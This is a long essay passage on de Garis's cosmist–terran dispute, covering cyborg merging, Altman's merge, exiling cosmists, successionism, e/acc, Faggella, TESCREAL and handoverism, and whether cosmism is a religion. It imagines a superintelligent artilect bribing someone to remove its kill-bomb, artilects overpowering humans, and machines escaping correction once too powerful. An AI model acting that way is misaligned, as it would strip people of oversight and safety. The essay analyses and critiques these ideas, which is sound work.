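The percentages are misleading, because a trillionth of an enormous capacity can be an entire human brain. If the baby's neurons carry on as before, the implant has taken nothing away. Villagers don't die when a city of ten million people grows up around them, though they may lose control of the local council. Which part of the child's mind decides what the child does matters much more than the percentages. The mother would have good reason to grieve if the implant decided everything and the baby's own brain could only watch.

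De Garis didn't hold to this view of identity himself. When another correspondent suggested copying human memories and thoughts into machines, de Garis replied that this would make the people copied "immortal" and that many would probably choose it for that reason. If a person can survive as a computer program, a baby can presumably survive an implant.

None of this would reassure the neighbours, who fear what the child could do to them. It could do the same things whether or not it was still the baby its mother gave birth to.

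### How a small mind might shape a large one

Goertzel agrees with de Garis that cyborgs don't resolve the dispute. In a passage that Prisco quotes in Mindplex, he compares merging a human brain with an artilect's to merging a cockroach's brain, or a bacterium, with a human one. Prisco accepts that his mind plus a bacterium's would just be his own mind, but argues that a small part can shape a much larger whole if it comes first. A child knows little but learns fast, and Prisco thinks the first few years fix the core of a person's character for life. He says he is still the child he once was. He suggests that a machine mind that grew up around his own might likewise remain close to him after it became superintelligent.

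This is a good reply to the argument from percentages. It works best if the machine part starts out nearly blank and learns from the person, and it doesn't work if someone attaches a finished artilect. Speed is also a problem, because a child's brain and an adult's run at about the same pace, but a mind running a million times faster would get through thirty years of thinking in about sixteen minutes. By the end of the first day, its human past would be a very small part of its experience. The person's values could still last, since a mind that cares about something has a reason not to edit that concern away.

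Even then, Prisco would have shown only that the hybrid is still Prisco. Terrans would also want to know who each of the other hybrids had been before merging, because a cruel man who kept his character while becoming a trillion times more capable would be worse for them than an indifferent machine.

Martine Rothblatt, who wrote *Virtually Human*, told Prisco that people will be able to copy their minds into computers by the time anyone can travel to the stars. She expects these uploaded humans to explore space with AIs. At their destination they could print new bodies from living cells while also continuing to exist as software. An upload avoids the grain-of-sugar problem at first, because it begins as a copy of a human mind with nothing added. But if the copying leaves the original person alive on Earth, that person can still be harmed, even with a copy on a starship.

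### Altman's merge and what came of it

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, brought the idea to a wider audience in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be. Without a merge, people might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.

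He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". But humans are already one species and have fought each other for dominance throughout their history. Mutual care would keep the peace, and merging doesn't guarantee that care. If artilects cared about people, the two could live together without merging.

Altman also used "merge" loosely. He thought the merge had already begun, with phones directing what people do, and could take the form of electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, cites a finding that 72 percent of American teenagers use AI for companionship. But confiding in a chatbot doesn't bring a teenager any closer to being an artilect, and the company that made the chatbot can still build one.

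Plans to connect brains physically to machines have attracted investment. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the laboratory wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence with devices that exchange much more information with the brain. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the first funding round at a reported $252 million. Bowden's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (2026) explains that the company says it will reach neurons through molecules and without surgery, whereas Elon Musk's Neuralink relies on computer chips.

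Such a device would let people tell an AI what they want more quickly, but the AI would remain a separate system on its own computers, which is much less than the cyborgs hoped for. The device might still help people keep up with AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will find it hard to keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster fusion with machines. But a better connection wouldn't make the brain think any faster, so people still couldn't check the work of a very large number of AIs.

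Altman's language has become milder. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", and in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres, who distinguishes improving humanity from replacing it, doesn't believe him. Torres predicts that billionaires would never let the masses join them in a digital afterlife. This prediction may be too pessimistic, since companies generally want as many customers as possible, and mobile phones reached most of the world. But phones took decades to spread that far, and even a ten-year head start could be decisive if minds improved as fast as cyborgs hope.

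### Sending the cosmists away

In his 1990 paper, de Garis briefly considered the alternative of sending whole populations of cosmist scientists and technicians by spacecraft to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects "and suffer the consequences". This would answer the complaint that cosmists gamble with other people's lives, but only if the artilects stayed there. De Garis noted that they might decide to return, and that they would easily overcome any defences the terrans had prepared.

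By 2001 de Garis also thought that other stars would be out of reach this century, since the nearest is 4.3 light years away. The cosmists would have to go somewhere closer, such as the asteroid belt. A radio message from there reaches Earth in well under an hour, so an artilect could cause trouble on Earth without travelling there. When a correspondent proposed putting a bomb inside every artilect, he answered that a clever artilect could bribe someone to remove the bomb, perhaps with a cure for cancer. An artilect in the asteroid belt could make a similar offer by radio.

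Exile also suits only some of the people who want artilects. Companies that build them for profit need customers on Earth, and armies want them nearby. New cosmists would also be born on Earth after the first had left, as de Garis recognized when he wrote that the dream would survive any defeat. Terrans would therefore still need a ban on Earth.

De Garis's terrans refuse the bargain anyway, saying their fears "will not be reduced with distance". They threaten to spy on every colony and destroy any that declares independence. De Garis imagined the cosmists responding with "Cosmosia", a secret colony of a few hundred people on an asteroid. The colonists would pose as a mining company or a religious order while they developed artilects and a weapon powerful enough to deter an attack. He compared the result to the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union.

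That standoff lasted because each side could destroy the other and neither found a way to escape retaliation. Cosmosia would exist to build something incomparably stronger than anything on Earth. Each year of peace would bring the colony closer to succeeding, so the terrans would do better to attack early, and the colonists would know it.

In one peaceful version, which de Garis thought "might just be" what happens, the cosmists get away and build artilects that then leave the solar system in search of bigger things. He still considered it unlikely, because billions of terrans would be more inventive than one colony and could design a missile that accelerates harder than a human crew could survive. That advantage would last only until the colony had a working artilect, after which, by his own estimates, the terrans would be hopelessly outmatched.

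### What would keep the two apart

Prisco hopes that most artilects will voluntarily leave for the stars and let ordinary humans keep the solar system. They might do so partly because there is far more matter elsewhere. The Earth has only about 1/450 of the mass of the Sun's planets, and the galaxy has hundreds of billions of other stars. In 1990 de Garis suggested that artilects who kept creating immortal offspring would run short of resources and might migrate into space to find more. He later speculated that some would rebuild themselves from particles far smaller than atoms, inside something like a neutron star, and find our much less dense world completely uninteresting.

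Even if artilects lived apart from people, a growing population of them could use up the nearest matter, including the Earth, before moving on, just as people have cleared forests while there was plenty of land elsewhere. Distance helps most against machines that are indifferent to people and would harm them only by accident, as builders destroy an anthill. It doesn't help against machines that want people dead, and machines that care about people could stay on Earth.

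Artilects might also keep people around out of need. The writer Howard Bloom told Prisco that humans could be to AI what gut bacteria are to humans, who need them to digest much of their food. Prisco likewise expects artilects to have "room and need" for people. It is hard to see what that need would be, since a machine that does everything better than people has no use for their labour. Being useful wouldn't guarantee people's safety either, since patients take antibiotics that kill useful gut bacteria by the billion.

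The artilects would worry that people left alone on Earth might build a rival. A settlement would probably have to forbid this, and the "embassy" that Prisco imagines for humans who want to join the artilects might also have to carry out inspections. Strict terrans could easily accept the ban, since they want no artilects on Earth either, but they would find it harder to accept artilects enforcing it.

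The most serious difficulty is that the balance of power would change after the agreement was signed. People can still prevent the first artilect from being built, which gives them bargaining power. Once artilects became more powerful than people, people could no longer punish them for breaking a promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can lead to war even when both sides would prefer peace, because the side losing its advantage has a reason to strike while it can. A treaty with the cosmists would not solve it, because the cosmists might not control what they had built. Engineers would have to ensure that the artilects themselves wanted to keep the agreement before they became too powerful to correct. If engineers could do that, there would be much less reason to send the artilects away.

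## How later writers have redrawn the divide

De Garis sorted people by whether they would build artilects. Later writers, few of whom use his terms, have sorted them by who they think should inherit the future, how fast they want AI development to go, or where their ideas come from. These classifications can separate people who would vote for the same ban and group cosmists with terrans.

### A quarrel at a birthday party

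At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Larry Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled the conversation in his book *Life 3.0*, as Landymore reports. Musk objected, and Page accused him of "speciesism". By Tegmark's account, Page was also nearly certain that things would turn out well if people left digital minds free.

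The two men disagreed about who should inherit the future, but both put money into building very intelligent machines. Page's company bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. According to Teslo, Musk took up AI to fight Page's view. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later started xAI. Both men are cosmists under de Garis's definition, which therefore doesn't capture their disagreement.

Page's position is now usually called "successionism", a word the AI researcher Andrew Critch coined. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reports that successionists would hand the world to AI even if people died out. The label applies to people based on what they think ought to happen, so it is closer to Goertzel's definition of a cosmist, which depends on ultimate values, than to de Garis's.

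Successionists also think it wrong to align AI with human values, that is, to give it the same goals people have, because machines might become morally better than we are. This is hard to defend, because somebody would have to check that a machine is morally better before handing it the world, and people have only their own moral standards to check it by. A researcher who tests a machine for kindness and honesty, and keeps changing it until it passes, is doing much of what alignment researchers do.

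### Speed as a cause

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Based Beff Jezos", founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He calls it a "meta-religion" and has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning living bodies such as ours.

Verdon argues from physics, in a passage that Kulveit (2025) quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. When energy flows through matter, Verdon says, the matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy, and life began this way. He concludes that futures in which matter has become better at capturing useful energy and turning it into entropy, or disorder, are exponentially more likely than others. One goal of e/acc is to speed up this process, which for Verdon means developing advanced AI as quickly as possible.

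Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow. A forest fire turns useful energy into disorder much faster than the trees did, but that is no reason to start one. And if such futures are exponentially more likely, people hardly need to help bring them about.

Accelerationists have well-known supporters. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his online biography and invested in Verdon's company. Vox counts both men among the prominent supporters of successionism. But Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is nearly the opposite of wanting machines to inherit the Earth. He shares Verdon's wish for speed, but it is much less clear that he shares his indifference to who survives.

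"Accelerationist" is thus the modern label closest to de Garis's own definition of a cosmist, since it depends on what people want to build. Its usual opposite, "doomer", depends on whether they think superintelligence is likely to kill or disempower people. Someone who thinks so may still build the machines, as Musk has for years.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks what kind of machine would deserve to succeed humanity. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself", according to a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Faggella says such a machine must be conscious and must have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to produce new kinds of experience and value. He compares consciousness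 to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further than people can.

Faggella calls his outlook "axiological cosmism". He is one of the few people in the present dispute to use de Garis's word, though he uses it for a theory of value. He thinks a successor should have an abundance of what he calls "potentia". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer, takes this to mean something like "the spark of life". If a former believer has to guess at the meaning, an engineer would struggle to tell whether a particular machine had enough potentia. Consciousness is a clearer requirement, but nobody has a reliable test for that either.

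Another difficulty is that the definition depends on what "you" would gladly prefer. Panickssery, for example, might never prefer any machine, however wise, so for her there would be no worthy successors. Faggella could reply that she ought to prefer one, but then he would need a standard of worth that doesn't rest on anyone's preference, and he would again have to explain potentia.

Faggella is a cosmist by Goertzel's test of ultimate values. His position is less clear by de Garis's test, because he wants the machine to be able to feel, a condition that de Garis's cosmists don't set. He has said his group argues, if anything, for slowing AI down to make sure it is going in the right direction. A consistent follower of his would vote with the terrans to stop the first superintelligence if it was likely to feel nothing.

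### What two reporters heard

In 2025 Faggella held symposia on the idea. About a hundred people came to one in a $30 million San Francisco mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. In September he held another at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Samuel attended on the condition of naming only the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

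Over drinks afterwards, the guests also disagreed with each other. Some hoped to keep an improved version of humanity going. A biologist wanted AI to work out how best to merge with people and then to direct both its own evolution and ours. He accepted that only a select group would survive. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. But libraries also contain human writing, and few people would say that humanity had survived if only its libraries had.

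David Price, who wrote about the same outlook for the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, had expected to find two camps in AI, optimists who thought they could align the machines and doomers who wanted a time-out. He also found people who asked what the big deal was, and he named them "cheerful apocalyptics". He included Richard Sutton, who told him that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. Sutton's statement is conditional, so someone could agree with it and still think that people are the best thing the universe has produced so far.

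How many people hold such views is uncertain. Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence is the guest list, but people go to talks they disagree with, and Faggella chose whom to invite. Jaron Lanier also thinks successionists are influential, though few, and Shapiro calls them a growing but still small chorus. During three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better took its place, but she didn't think the position was common. None of these impressions comes from a count. A survey of staff at the AI companies would be more informative, provided it had separate questions about extinction, giving up control and changing into something else, since the guests on the hotel balcony in New York would have differed in their answers.

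### Musk and the bootloader

Musk's remarks show how hard it can be to tell whether someone is a successionist. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately more and more probable. In April 2025 he again said that this increasingly appeared to be the case, but did not say he hoped otherwise. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

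Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, collects some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk, the richest man in the world, was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, that Musk had recast an old warning and still worried about AI safety.

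The metaphor leaves room for both readings. In *The Silicon Man*, an Arena Magazine essay sympathetic to the successionists, Ginevra Davis points out that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader. Two weeks after the post, Musk described to his biographer Walter Isaacson a future in which people survive in much the same way. In the Chinese version of the interview, Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he says that people cannot expect to keep control of minds a million times cleverer than theirs. He says a superintelligence may treat them as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. He hopes to make this more likely by giving AI a love of truth and a curiosity about the universe, so that it finds human civilisation worth preserving.

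Musk doesn't seem to want people to die out, and Marcus's reading goes further than the evidence. But the comparison with chimpanzees is not very reassuring, because chimpanzees need reserves only because people took most of their forest, and people decide how large the reserves are. A curious superintelligence might also want to experiment on people.

Between 2014 and 2026, Musk's attitude changed but his forecast stayed much the same. Davis traces the forecast to a meeting in 2012 with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars would save humanity if disaster struck the Earth, and Hassabis answered that a hostile AI could follow the colonists there. Musk has been building AI since 2015, so he has been a cosmist in de Garis's sense all that time. In 2014 he judged the outcome by what it would mean for people, but in the 2026 post he judged people by what they would have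 produced, as a cosmist in Goertzel's sense would.

### Why the idea might spread

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he mostly leaves that aside and asks why people come to believe it. He thinks believing it relieves distress. Most people who work on AI know the argument that it might escape human control, yet they are helping to build it and think of themselves as good, which is an uncomfortable combination. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, want to be on the winning side of history, and find it hard to believe that technical progress could be bad.

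A belief that removes the discomfort is pleasant to hold, and people will pass it on whether or not it is true. Successionism removes much of it, because if AI is humanity's rightful heir, then the people building it are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. People can also put the belief together from ideas they already know, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, and Moravec's and Sutton's picture of AIs as our children.

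Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to the work, and to grow as AI improves. Researchers could test this by questioning people before they join AI companies and again some years later. Comparing AI company staff with programmers elsewhere who know as much about AI would be less conclusive, because successionists may be keener than others to work at AI companies. If Kulveit is right, those most troubled by their work should be the most likely to convert, and they should feel better afterwards. Researchers could also ask half of a group of volunteers to think about their own part in a dangerous project, then have the whole group read the same successionist essay. The half who were asked should find the essay more convincing.

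The theory is harder to test than this suggests because people can comfort themselves with beliefs other than successionism. Kulveit mentions people who tell themselves that it is better for the good guys to build AI first, or that the risk isn't very high. Unless he can predict who will adopt which belief, a troubled engineer who never becomes a successionist isn't evidence against his theory.

De Garis is an awkward case for him. Much as the theory would predict, De Garis became a cosmist while building the brains he feared, but he still had nightmares about artilects. One man's experience can't refute a claim about how ideas spread through a population, though it suggests that believing in the successor doesn't always ease a person's conscience.

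A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that somebody could write much the same thing about AI safety, because people who dread becoming obsolete might be drawn to a story in which the machines are the villains and the worriers save the world. The commenter also thought it bad form to explain an opponent's psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the "doom memeplex", his word for a bundle of ideas that spread together, and granted that he could have used more than one example. A belief's emotional appeal, whether it comforts or frightens, does not show whether it is true.

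His essay does end with some direct answers to the successionists. The most useful is that they tend to defend the modest claim that some handover to machines might one day be desirable, then act as if they had established the bolder claim that the machines we will get if nobody intervenes are good enough. Faggella's talk of worthiness supports only the modest claim, which isn't enough to justify a company building whatever it can as fast as it can.

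### One family or several

Kulveit treats successionists and safety researchers as opponents, but Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement, group them together. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians want to settle space and to create or become many kinds of posthuman mind, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists try to think and decide better, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the evidence available, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

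Gebru and Torres trace all seven ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that AI enthusiasts and doomers share this ancestry and much of their outlook. Enthusiasts promise that machines will create a paradise and doomers warn of an apocalypse, but both treat superintelligence as the most important thing in the world. Gebru and Torres say that both groups also distract people from the harm AI is already doing. On this view, the cosmists and the terrans are part of the same movement, which fits the fact that de Garis belonged to both groups.

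The claim of eugenic ancestry has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of the British Eugenics Society. But Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the mathematics of correlation, were also eugenicists, and using correlation today does not continue their campaign. To show that eugenic aims survive, one has to look at what people want now.

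Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that Gebru and Torres confuse the premises of a debate with the beliefs of the people in it. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. They can argue because they agree that human minds are not unique, that AI matters enormously, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. Learning the phrase "liberal democracy" would help the peasant, but not if he concluded that the two parties wanted the same things. People who accept one of the seven beliefs also don't always accept the others. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being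 transhumanists, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

TESCREAL is nearly useless as a guide to who would support a ban on superintelligence. It groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen, who would fight a ban, and sets him against Torres, who, according to Brennan, supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. In de Garis's scheme, Yudkowsky and Torres would both be terrans, at least for now.

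Brennan goes too far, however, in saying that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". If somebody proved that superintelligence was perfectly safe, Yudkowsky would lose his reason for opposing it, but Torres would still object to a future in which posthumans, beings too different from us to count as human, took our place.

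### Replacement by machines or by ourselves

Torres (2026) takes up that objection in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. By October 2026 the word "successionism" had spread well beyond AI circles. The statistician Olle Häggström had written an essay about it, as Samuel had in Vox. Torres thinks the attention is misplaced because it suggests that only successionists want humanity replaced. Torres thinks a larger group also want posthumans to take over from our species, but reject successionism because they want the posthumans to be "extensions of us". They would merge with machines, or copy their minds into computers, and live on as digital beings. Successionists would instead build new minds from scratch, which Torres compares to an invasive species let loose on an island.

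Torres's examples include Sam Altman, because he hopes for a merge; Dario Amodei, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations"; and the investor Peter Thiel. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which a columnist asked Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for some time, then said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

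De Garis had already made the same distinction between his cosmists and his cyborgs, and he thought it would hardly matter to a terran. Torres reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument.

Torres distinguishes the "replacement view" that posthumans should take our place from the "coexistence view" that they should exist alongside ordinary people. Many of those Torres criticises would say they hold the coexistence view. Torres thinks coexistence is hopeless, because in a world run by posthumans, ordinary people would be useless and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted, so "obviously, our species would die out".

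Posthumans might not let ordinary people disappear. People spend a great deal on elderly parents who no longer work, and posthumans who had once been human would have parents and friends who had stayed human. Their affection might fade over centuries, and a few posthumans without any could do great damage, so Torres may be right about the long run. But someone who doesn't share this forecast can want posthumans without wanting ordinary people to disappear. Calling that person a "pro-extinctionist" repeats de Garis's mistake of treating a possible consequence of someone's choice as their goal.

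"Extinction" also covers two very different events. Our species would be extinct if machines killed everyone, or if every person chose, over several generations, to become something else and nobody died of it. Torres is right that the two groups disagree less than they think about whether Homo sapiens should last, but they disagree a great deal about whether anybody should be killed.

### How many questions there are

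The writers discussed so far mostly argue about who survives. *AI: ‘Handoverism’* (Parekh, 2026) describes "handoverism", a word that spread through Silicon Valley in November 2026. Handoverists expect humanity to survive but to let AI run the world, and many of them think this would be good. Teslo found the idea much more common in San Francisco than successionism. An engineer at one of the big laboratories told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other, and that he was more afraid of everybody dying. The writer Scott Alexander has described several versions of handoverism. In the most extreme, which he calls "God", people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is entirely on their side and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

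Neither of de Garis's labels fits the handoverists. He called the issue "species dominance", and they would give dominance to the machines, so they are not terrans. But they don't accept the death of humanity, and many of them work on AI safety to prevent it, so they are not cosmists either. De Garis treated dominance and survival as one question because he thought that people who had lost control would be at the mercy of the artilects. He was right about that, but some people would rather be at the mercy of a kind master than go on as they are.

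People can also lose control without deciding to give it up, even if none of them is a cosmist or wants a superintelligence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people's interests largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. As machines come to do nearly everything better and more cheaply, that need goes away, and anyone who insists on employing people loses to competitors that use machines.

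People could also keep control without surviving as biological humans. If everyone became a digital mind, the beings in charge would be former humans, or at least copies of them. That makes four possible futures, and each has its supporters.

| | People, or what they have turned into, are in charge | Machines are in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans live on | Terrans | Handoverists |
| Biological humans are gone | Torres's "extensions of us" | Successionists |

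Some writers would still prefer a single dividing line. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (Thomas, 2025) examines the idea that "up-wingers", who want radical technology, and "down-wingers", who resist it, will replace the left and the right. De Garis expected much the same of the dispute over species dominance. Up-wingers have traditionally seen technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes, because they believe enough intelligence would solve every other problem. But intelligence can't settle who should be in charge of it, which is what all four groups in the table disagree about.

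Ranking people on a single line by how human they want the future to be also doesn't separate those who want to stop AI from those who don't, as it would if values decided policy. Torres would be at the human end. Yudkowsky would be far from it if Torres is right that he would ideally like digital beings to live in vast computer simulations. Andreessen, who wants people to remain masters of their machines, would be somewhere between them, yet he wants to speed AI up while the other two want to stop it.

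Describing the divide therefore takes at least three questions: whether to build superintelligence now, who should be in charge afterwards, and whether biological humans should live on. It also requires people's forecasts, which explain how those with such different hopes can want the same policy. Yudkowsky would change sides if he came to believe that the machines were safe, and a follower of Faggella would do so on learning that the machines felt nothing.

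## In what sense cosmism resembles a religion

De Garis thought that something close to religious faith makes some people want so badly to build machines that may kill them. He expected cosmism to be like a religion to its followers, and to him it already was one. Whether he was right depends on what makes something a religion, and scholars have answered that question in three main ways.

One way to define religion is by what people believe. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed that religion is, at a minimum, belief in spiritual beings. His definition covers belief in gods, ghosts and ancestors and excludes football clubs, but it is hard to apply to Buddhists whose practice doesn't involve gods.

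Another kind of definition is based on what a religion does for people. The sociologist Émile Durkheim wrote in 1912 that religion consists of beliefs and practices about sacred things, which unite those who share them in one moral community. Later writers stressed that it helps people deal with suffering and death. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010) quotes the historian David Chidester, who calls religion "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition is so broad that a biology class comparing people with apes and computers might count.

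In the 1960s the philosopher William Alston listed nine features that religions tend to have: gods, sacred objects, rituals centred on those objects, a moral code that the gods approve, feelings such as awe, prayer, a picture of the world, a way of life based on that picture, and a group held together by all of these. No single feature is essential. Something with eight of the nine is plainly a religion, and something with three or four is a borderline case.

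### A religion for scientists

In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis wrote that he looks on the traditional religions with "the cynical disdain of a scientist", and he counted souls, miracles and virgin births as superstitions from before science. But he had also read that there are 5,000 to 10,000 cultures in the world and that virtually all of them invented gods. Although he took the contradictions between these gods as evidence against them, he thought that so many cultures having gods showed a real hunger. He felt this hunger himself as he got older, which he thought was probably mainly because so many of his friends were dying. He understood why some men become monks, though he thought monks waste their lives on fictions.

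His "scientific religion" argument starts from that hunger:

1. Most people, scientists included, have a religious longing.
2. The traditional religions can't satisfy someone who takes science seriously.
3. Cosmism offers awe and a purpose, and nothing in it conflicts with science.
4. Therefore cosmism can satisfy scientists where the traditional religions can't.

De Garis wrote that he was "deeply moved" when this occurred to him. The second step is too strong, because plenty of working scientists go to church. The third shows little, because science doesn't rule out a civilisation of intelligent squid on some distant planet either, and that is no reason to believe in one. Even if all the steps are right, they show only that some scientists would find cosmism attractive. In part de Garis meant only that, since he added that artilects are more likely to be built if many scientists come to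 feel as he does. But he also listed the argument among the reasons for building them, and a longing to build something doesn't show that anyone should.

If the hunger comes from grief, cosmism does little to relieve it. De Garis didn't expect to live to see an artilect, and he never suggested that one would bring back his wife. He hoped to leave a mark, as he believed the pharaohs had hoped to do by building the pyramids, and wrote that "an artilect would be a magnificent pyramid". The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this "symbolic immortality", the sense that one lives on through children, work or a nation. It comforts many people who have no religion. But a monument keeps its builder's memory alive only if someone sees it and thinks of him. De Garis also wrote that an artilect talking to a human being would be rather like a human being talking to a rock, which suggests that artilects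 might take little interest in who built them.

### Gods that people could build

In the "building gods" argument, de Garis imagined an artilect, a superintelligent machine, that could turn one chemical element into another inside its own body. He called such a creature "an object of worship" for a man in his profession. He saw its great advantage over older gods as the fact that people could build one, so cosmists would be "god builders".

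Cosmism is hard to describe as a belief in gods, mainly because no artilect exists. People generally pray to gods they think already exist, and those who wait for a messiah expect an existing God to send him. An artilect would also be made of ordinary matter and have a beginning, but this wouldn't disqualify it as a god, since Zeus had parents and grew up in a cave. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, who trained to serve congregations of atheists, recalls a remark that fits cosmism better. It came from one of his teachers, who had always said there was no God but had "never said there wouldn't be one in the future". By Tylor's definition, a cosmist who takes this view is planning a religion but doesn't yet have one.

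Ten years after the manuscript, de Garis (2011), in *From cosmism to deism*, went further and suggested that a god may exist already. He reasoned as follows:

1. The physicist Alan Guth has worked out on paper how somebody might create a "baby universe". If a human being can get that far, an artilect might be able to do it.
2. A trillion trillion stars in the visible universe are probably billions of years older than the Sun. Intelligent life may have evolved near some of them and built artilects long ago.
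3. An artilect in some other universe may therefore have created ours, in which case our universe has a creator, and a creator is a deity.

The second step doesn't support the third as well as it seems to. Artilects around older stars in our universe can't have made our universe, because they came after it. At most, their existence would show that universes like ours tend to produce artilects. De Garis still has to assume that an earlier universe was like ours. He also argued that the constants of physics seem finely tuned for life, and that the laws of physics are so mathematical that a mathematician might have written them. He admitted that the tuning has other possible explanations. There may be vast numbers of universes, most of them lifeless, or there may be only one consistent way to make a universe.

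He described himself as open to such a creator. He called belief in a god who cares about individual people ridiculous, because millions of victims of the last century's wars and purges had trusted in one and died anyway. So he thinks the only god that may already exist is one that wouldn't answer prayers, and he proposed a new science, "hyper-physics", to study it. Judged by belief alone, this is only faintly religious, and many eighteenth-century deists believed more.

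### Whether awe is a reason to build

De Garis suspected that the religious argument would be one of the cosmists' strongest. Its appeal comes from awe, but awe is a response to size and power, and is little evidence that a thing is good. Some of the scientists who watched the first atomic explosion in 1945 were awestruck, but their awe was not a reason to set off another. Edmund Burke observed in the eighteenth century that terrible things can delight us as long as they are at some distance.

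Hugo de Garis's own examples show that anyone can feel this kind of awe without risking any lives. He owned many books with large glossy photographs of galaxies, and he looked forward to a holographic projector that would fill his living room with the Andromeda galaxy. He imagined zooming in from there to a star, a planet, a couple having a picnic, the skin of the man's hand, and finally a quark. He also felt awe at artilects for decades when none existed, so even that awe doesn't require building them.

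A cosmist might answer that awe is sometimes a sign of real value. Parents feel it at the birth of a child, and people moved by a great cathedral are not making a mistake. This is partly right. Medieval masons spent their lives on cathedrals they knew they would never see finished, and many were probably better off for having the work. Awe can give people a good reason to devote their own lives to something, but it is a much weaker reason to risk the lives of people who don't feel it.

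De Garis also gave the best argument against relying on the strength of the feeling. He admired how Islam, which he regarded as a human invention, had suddenly given the Arabs a purpose and the energy to conquer North Africa. He expected cosmism to produce the same "energy and fanaticism". But if millions of people can devote themselves completely to beliefs he considered false, complete devotion, including his own, is no evidence that its object deserves it.

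### Geraci's three marks

The best-known comparison between AI and religion is Geraci's. He leaves aside general definitions and compares popular books on AI with one kind of religious writing, the Jewish and Christian apocalypses. According to Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, both have three marks:

- The writer feels alienated from the present world.
- The writer looks forward to a perfect new world.
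- Human beings will be transformed so that they can live in it, in purified bodies.

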